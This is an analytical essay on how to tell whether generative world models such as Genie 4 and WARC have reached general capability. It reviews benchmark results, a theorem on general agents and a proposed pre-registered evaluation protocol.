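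Other schemes also do not set a threshold for general capability. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) ranks models as plausible, controllable or actionable, where "actionable" means that the predictions help an agent decide. Liu and colleagues expect an interactive world model to offer fine control, long consistency and real-time response, but a model of a single game could offer all three.

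People who talk about a threshold could mean any of these:

- One model correctly simulates many unfamiliar environments.
- Agents that train only inside the model become competent at many real tasks.
- The model's verdicts on agents can replace most real trials.

A model could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. It might rank finished policies well, for example, but contain a flaw that any policy trained inside it would learn to exploit.

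### Simulating unfamiliar environments

The best evidence would be a model that produces correct outcomes under rules its training data did not contain, checked against a reference engine (the original program, run on the same actions). Attractive demonstrations, a better FVD or success in a game the model saw in training would not be enough.

The closest result on unfamiliar rules comes from very simple games. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. It identifies 69 rules, or mechanics, in 20 of the games, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. The game programs record when each mechanic takes effect and which cells it changes. The score covers only those cells, because a model that copies the previous frame gets 98.8% of all cells right.

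The model, WARC, first trained on human play in other games. In a new game, it predicts each frame, receives the real one, and updates all 35 million parameters before the next prediction. In the table, a mechanic counts as learned if a model's accuracy on it reaches 80% and stays at least that high until the recordings end.

| Model | Accuracy before any exposure | Accuracy over all exposures | Mechanics learned |
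|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 3.7% | 69.1% | 81% |
| WARC without updates | 1.8% | 18.4% | 14% |
| WARC without earlier training | 3.9% | 35.0% | 49% |
| Looking up similar patches seen earlier | 0.1% | 32.9% | 23% |
| Dreamer 3 | 14.2% | 25.9% | 9% |

Training on other games hardly helped WARC predict new rules before it had seen examples of them, but it did help WARC learn them faster afterwards. When Onoda and colleagues left examples of a mechanic out of the updates, WARC predicted that mechanic about as accurately as it did without any updates, so it was learning particular rules and not just the look of the game. A general world model might therefore be one that learns new rules quickly, rather than one that already contains them.

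This is still far from simulating a new world. WARC predicts one step at a time from real frames, so the test includes no rollouts. The games are also deterministic, show nearly everything on screen and wait for the player to move. Half of the mechanics that WARC learned each took more than about 80 exposures.

Tests on realistic video produce much lower scores. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AxE*, recorded people and simulated robots handling objects, then changed the action, the surroundings or both. In one case, a person moves a marker wrapped in a towel, and in a variant the wrapping is paper. A vision-language model, helped by software that tracks objects, turns each video into a list of timed events. The main score, Fidelity, is

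Fidelity = 100 × 2M / (Nᵣ + N₉)

where Nᵣ is the number of events in the real video, N₉ the number in the generated one, and M the number that match in both timing and content. If the real video has three events, the generated one has four, and two match, the score is 100 × 4/7, or 57.

The best of twenty models scored 13. Among the 13 models that work from a prompt and a first frame, events often happened at about the right time, but at most 26% of these events had the right content. Scores also changed a lot between the original scenes and their variants. Evoke Turbo followed camera paths more accurately than the other models but had the lowest Fidelity, 0.68, so good camera control is weak evidence that the right things happen.

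A score of 100 isn't a realistic target, because a prompt and a first frame can lead to several reasonable outcomes and the real video shows only one. The models also don't receive a user's actions as the video plays. *StatePlay* (2026) does test game world models, and finds that they generate plausible play but struggle to preserve rules that depend on the game's state. *WorldRuler* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which users invent the rules and a rule may affect an object that hasn't yet come into view.

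### Training agents for many tasks

For agents, the evidence would be success outside the model, on many tasks, after training only inside it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the aim of a generalist agent as finding the policy π that achieves

max E₍ₑ,₉₎ [ Σₜ r₉(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here e is an environment, g is a task, and r₉ is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ during that task. E is the average over environments, tasks and chance events. The result depends heavily on which environments are included. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time in 95 kitchens but never in five hospitals averages about 90%. A claim of generality therefore needs a stated range of environments and the results for the worst of them.

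The nearest results are narrow. World-Gymnast improved a policy on four tasks with one type of real robot, Dreamer 4 learned one game, and SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3 carried over to other worlds generated by Genie 3.

### Replacing real trials

The standard for replacing trials can be made fairly exact. Suppose developers use real trials to correct the success rate from a very large number of generated scenes, as described earlier. If the real success rate is about 50% and the model's mistakes are balanced between false successes and false failures, each real trial provides as much information as about

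0.25 / d

ordinary trials, where d is the share of scenes in which the model and the robot disagree. To replace half of the real trials, this number has to be 2, so the model can be wrong in at most one scene in eight. To replace nine in ten, it can be wrong in only one scene in 40.

Even a perfect simulator can't meet the stricter standard if the robot's own results vary too much. If the robot succeeds half the time from the same starting position, no model can predict the result of each attempt. Evaluators should run the robot twice in each scene to measure how often the two results differ.

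The Veo simulator comes closest on unfamiliar scenes, but its correlation of 0.86 with real success rates compares averages, not individual attempts.

### What would count as evidence

| Ability | Would count | Would not count | Nearest result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar rules | Correct outcomes under rules absent from training | New scenery with familiar rules | Onoda and colleagues: 81% of mechanics learned in unseen grid games |
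| Length of correct operation | Outcomes that match the reference engine for a stated time | Sharp pictures for hours | MASS: Snake states scored 91 out of 100 after 100 steps and 1 after 600 |
| Unseen events | A candle that has burned down by the right amount when the user looks back | A room that looks the same on return | LingBot-World: 0.81 out of 1 for events out of view, but 0.45 for unchanged objects |
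| Several users | Lasting changes that are correct for everyone | Views that agree but are both wrong | MultiWorldBench: best average 21, compared with 92 for the real game |
| Transfer | Gains on many real tasks over the same amount of training elsewhere | Higher scores in the worlds used for practice | World-Gymnast: 68% on four robot tasks, compared with 45% for a conventional simulator |
| Improvement with scale | A correct forecast, made before training, of a larger model's score on unfamiliar rules | A larger model with a better FVD | MIRA: larger models held more readable information about the ball's position |

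The last row needs a forecast because a trend on familiar scenes may not continue on unfamiliar ones, as Kang and colleagues found with simulated balls.

### Are generated worlds a stepping stone to AGI?

Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments a "key stepping stone" to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It has used the phrase since Genie 3, when Parker-Holder and Fruchter justified the claim by arguing that a world model could provide endless training environments. Rivas and colleagues add that Google DeepMind's earlier agents mastered particular environments, such as chess and Go, but AGI would have to cope with the diversity of the real world.

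Odyssey makes a similar argument about experience. Cameron believes that progress towards more general agents depends less and less on model design and more on the experiences available in training, especially on whether an agent can seek out experiences that improve its abilities. He suggests that policies trained entirely in generated multiplayer worlds may generalise to unfamiliar environments and partners, but Odyssey's announcement of Agora-1 includes no results on this.

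TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* objects that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation. It also points out that AGI has no official definition, so a company can claim progress towards it without saying how much is left or what would prove that the company had achieved it.

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes a more technical version of the sceptics' case by comparing 200 papers with what a traditional simulator can do. It argues that current world models sample from patterns in their training data instead of solving for how a physical system evolves. It concludes that they can already replace simulators for interaction and control in some settings, but can't guarantee that their output obeys physical laws or reproduce long runs reliably.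 Only 6 of the 163 papers that built a system let users query the state of objects or physical parameters while it ran.

Defenders have reasonable replies. World-Gymnast showed that a world model can be useful for training without being accurate in every respect. If a model's errors vary from one generated world to another, an agent can't rely on any particular error and may learn behaviour that works despite them. A model that samples outcomes instead of solving for them would still be good enough for most purposes if it reliably produced the right ones. The count of 6 in 163 shows that few developers have built a way to query the state, not that they can't build one.

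The word "unlimited" is a weaker point in the stepping-stone argument, because agents need variety in how worlds behave. Genie 4 can generate a stained-glass river or a station in 1980s Japan, but a robot trained in a million worlds with different scenery and the same wrong friction would learn the same mistake in all of them. Google DeepMind has published no measurement of how much behavior varies across Genie 4's worlds.

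Agents also can't use generated experience to learn facts about the real world that the recordings neither contain nor imply. If no recording shows how a new glue sets, practising with the model's version won't help. Agents would have to try the real glue and use the results to correct the model. Odyssey's plan for agents and world models to improve each other addresses this problem, but PROWL, the working example, relies on the real game for its corrections.

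It is therefore plausible that generated worlds are a stepping stone. That is a much weaker claim than saying they are near a threshold, because a tool can help researchers build general agents without being general itself.

### What the theorem about general agents proves

A mathematical result seems at first to support a stronger link. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a broad enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

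- The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent has at least two actions, observes the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- It can pursue goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

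Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Someone who observes only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot has to choose between two goals before it starts: the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than k times. A capable robot picks "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 95. The value of k at which it switches, near 70, indicates the probability of the door opening that its choices depend on.

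If P is 0.5 and δ is 10%, the estimate is within 0.075 of P for n = 101 and within 0.024 for n = 1,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. But if P is 0.01 and n is 101, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P. The agent could treat such a rare event as impossible and still meet the conditions.

Richens and colleagues also show that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, since nobody can work out the environment's probabilities from their choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or sometimes choose at random, and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough.

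The theorem shows that a general agent must have a world model, but not that a system with a world model is a general agent. Minecraft's own program is a perfect model of Minecraft, but it doesn't plan how to find a diamond. A model predicts what each action would do, and something else has to choose the goal and search for a good plan. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ different 20-step plans. With unlimited computing power, an agent could use a perfect model to find a good plan for any well-defined goal, but real agents have to search efficiently with an imperfect model.

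Onoda and colleagues used WARC to guide a simple program that explores the games. This raised the program's official score on the public games from 0.15 to 0.46. The score on hidden games was 0.20. The official score compares the number of actions the program needs with the number people need. Better prediction helped, but the program still had to explore well and work out the goal of each level.

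The theorem also concerns many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires more knowledge, including which variables cause changes in which others. The proof also doesn't require the model to produce video. The theorem is a good reason to expect that general agents will predict accurately, but not that they will learn to do so in worlds like Genie's.

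### When Gemini plans what Genie draws

Gemini can plan and check the events that Genie 4 draws, a role The Indian Express compares to a director's. Any general ability may therefore belong to Gemini rather than to Genie 4.

*State World Models* (2026) takes this division further. A program carries out the rules, and a video model only generates the pictures. Each game came with its own program, so the same video model worked for a town to explore, a dating story and a turn-based duel without further training. The system can switch to new rules easily, but the video model hasn't learned any of them.

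Developers could measure what each part contributes by removing or replacing one at a time. Suppose Genie 4 with Gemini gets 80% of events right under unfamiliar rules, Genie 4 alone gets 20%, and Gemini with an older video model gets 70%. Gemini would then account for most of the success. The result might differ for events too fast or too detailed to describe in text. Gemini can specify in text that a cup falls off a table, but Genie has to generate how it bounces.

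Someone who only wants a place to train agents can judge the system as a whole. But the division between the video model and the rest of the system matters for the claim that a network can learn how worlds work from recordings, because a better planner could raise the score without improving what the video model has learned.

### Would the threshold look like a jump?

A test can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each new model halves ε, the chance of an error at each step, and a run passes only if every step is correct. If errors are independent, the pass rate for n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

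| Error per step | Average steps to the first error | Pass rate, 100 steps | Pass rate, 1,000 steps | Pass rate, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 61% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.25% | 400 | 78% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.125% | 800 | 88% | 29% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.063% | 1,600 | 94% | 54% | 0.2% |
| 0.031% | 3,200 | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 0.016% | 6,400 | 98% | 86% | 21% |

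On the 1,000-step test, the first two models appear useless, and then the pass rate rises from 8% to 54% over two more generations. On the 10,000-step test, no progress is visible until the fifth model. The average number of steps to the first error doubles with each generation, so it signals a coming rise earlier than either pass rate. Real errors depend on one another, so actual curves will have different shapes, but any long test that a single mistake can fail will still hide early progress.

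Some jumps could be real. Adding a lasting record of the world to a model that has none could greatly improve its memory in a single release. Practical value can also rise quickly while accuracy improves slowly. By the formula above, reducing disagreement with the real robot from 10% to 2.5% of scenes raises the value of each real trial from 2.5 ordinary trials to 10. And if better world models train better agents, which then find more of the models' mistakes, progress could speed up. Nobody has yet shown that this cycle can continue for long without corrections from a real environment.

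Errors would most likely fall gradually, with sudden changes in what people can use the models for. Different uses would also become practical at different times, since a wrong bounce is acceptable in a game but not for a robot.

### A test that could be specified in advance

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful template, a protocol called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment freely, with no reward. It is then scored only on what it does in a modified version that has a goal. One task is to notice when a rule has changed. People did better than five language models in all 43 small grid worlds, but those models date from 2025, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

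A test for learned interactive world models could adapt this design as follows:

1. **Hidden environments.** An independent evaluator builds 50 environments, each with a reference engine, and reveals them only after developers have submitted a finished model.
2. **Altered rules.** Each environment has an ordinary version and one that looks identical but has a changed rule. For example, dropped objects might rise, or candles might burn only while nobody is looking.
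3. **Fixed adaptation data.** The model receives one hour of recorded play with actions for each version, in which the changed rule takes effect 50 times. Every developer has the same computing budget, and nobody may write code for a particular environment by hand.
4. **Comparison with the engine.** The evaluator runs the same new actions in the model and the engine, and scores only the things that should change. Where chance is involved, the evaluator repeats the run many times and compares how often each outcome occurs.
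5. **New agents.** Agents train only inside the model and then act in the engine. For comparison, other agents imitate the recorded hour or train directly in the engine.
6. **Real places.** The evaluator repeats the exercise in ten real workspaces, where a robot's results replace the engine as the reference.

The following pass marks are illustrative. Evaluators would have to choose their own before seeing any results.

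| Ability | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar rules | At least 90% of outcomes correct in 45 of the 50 altered environments |
| Dependence on familiar rules | Altered versions score no more than 5 points below ordinary ones |
| Length of correct operation | A median of 10 minutes before the first wrong outcome |
| Unseen events | 90% correct after one minute out of view |
| Several users | Four live players, scoring within 5 points of the engine on agreement, lasting changes and conflicts |
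| Training agents | At least 90% of the success rate of agents trained in the engine, in 45 of the 50 altered environments |
| Real-world transfer | Better than imitation of the same recordings in 8 of the 10 workspaces |
| Replacing trials | Wrong about the robot in at most 1 scene in 40 |
| Improvement with scale | The developer's forecast, filed before training, is within 5 points of the result |

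The marks for unfamiliar rules, operating time, unseen events and several users test whether the model can simulate new environments. The marks for training agents and real-world transfer test whether it can produce competent agents. The mark for replacing trials belongs to neither group. An evaluator should report these results separately, since an average could hide a complete failure on one. Developers who combine a world model with a language model would submit the whole system and each part alone.

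Fifty environments are enough to detect large differences but not to measure a pass rate precisely. If a model passed in 45 of them, its true pass rate across similar environments could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The result would apply only to the kinds of environment the evaluator sampled from, so the evaluator would have to publish a description of them beforehand. Each set of environments could be used only once, because later models could train on it.
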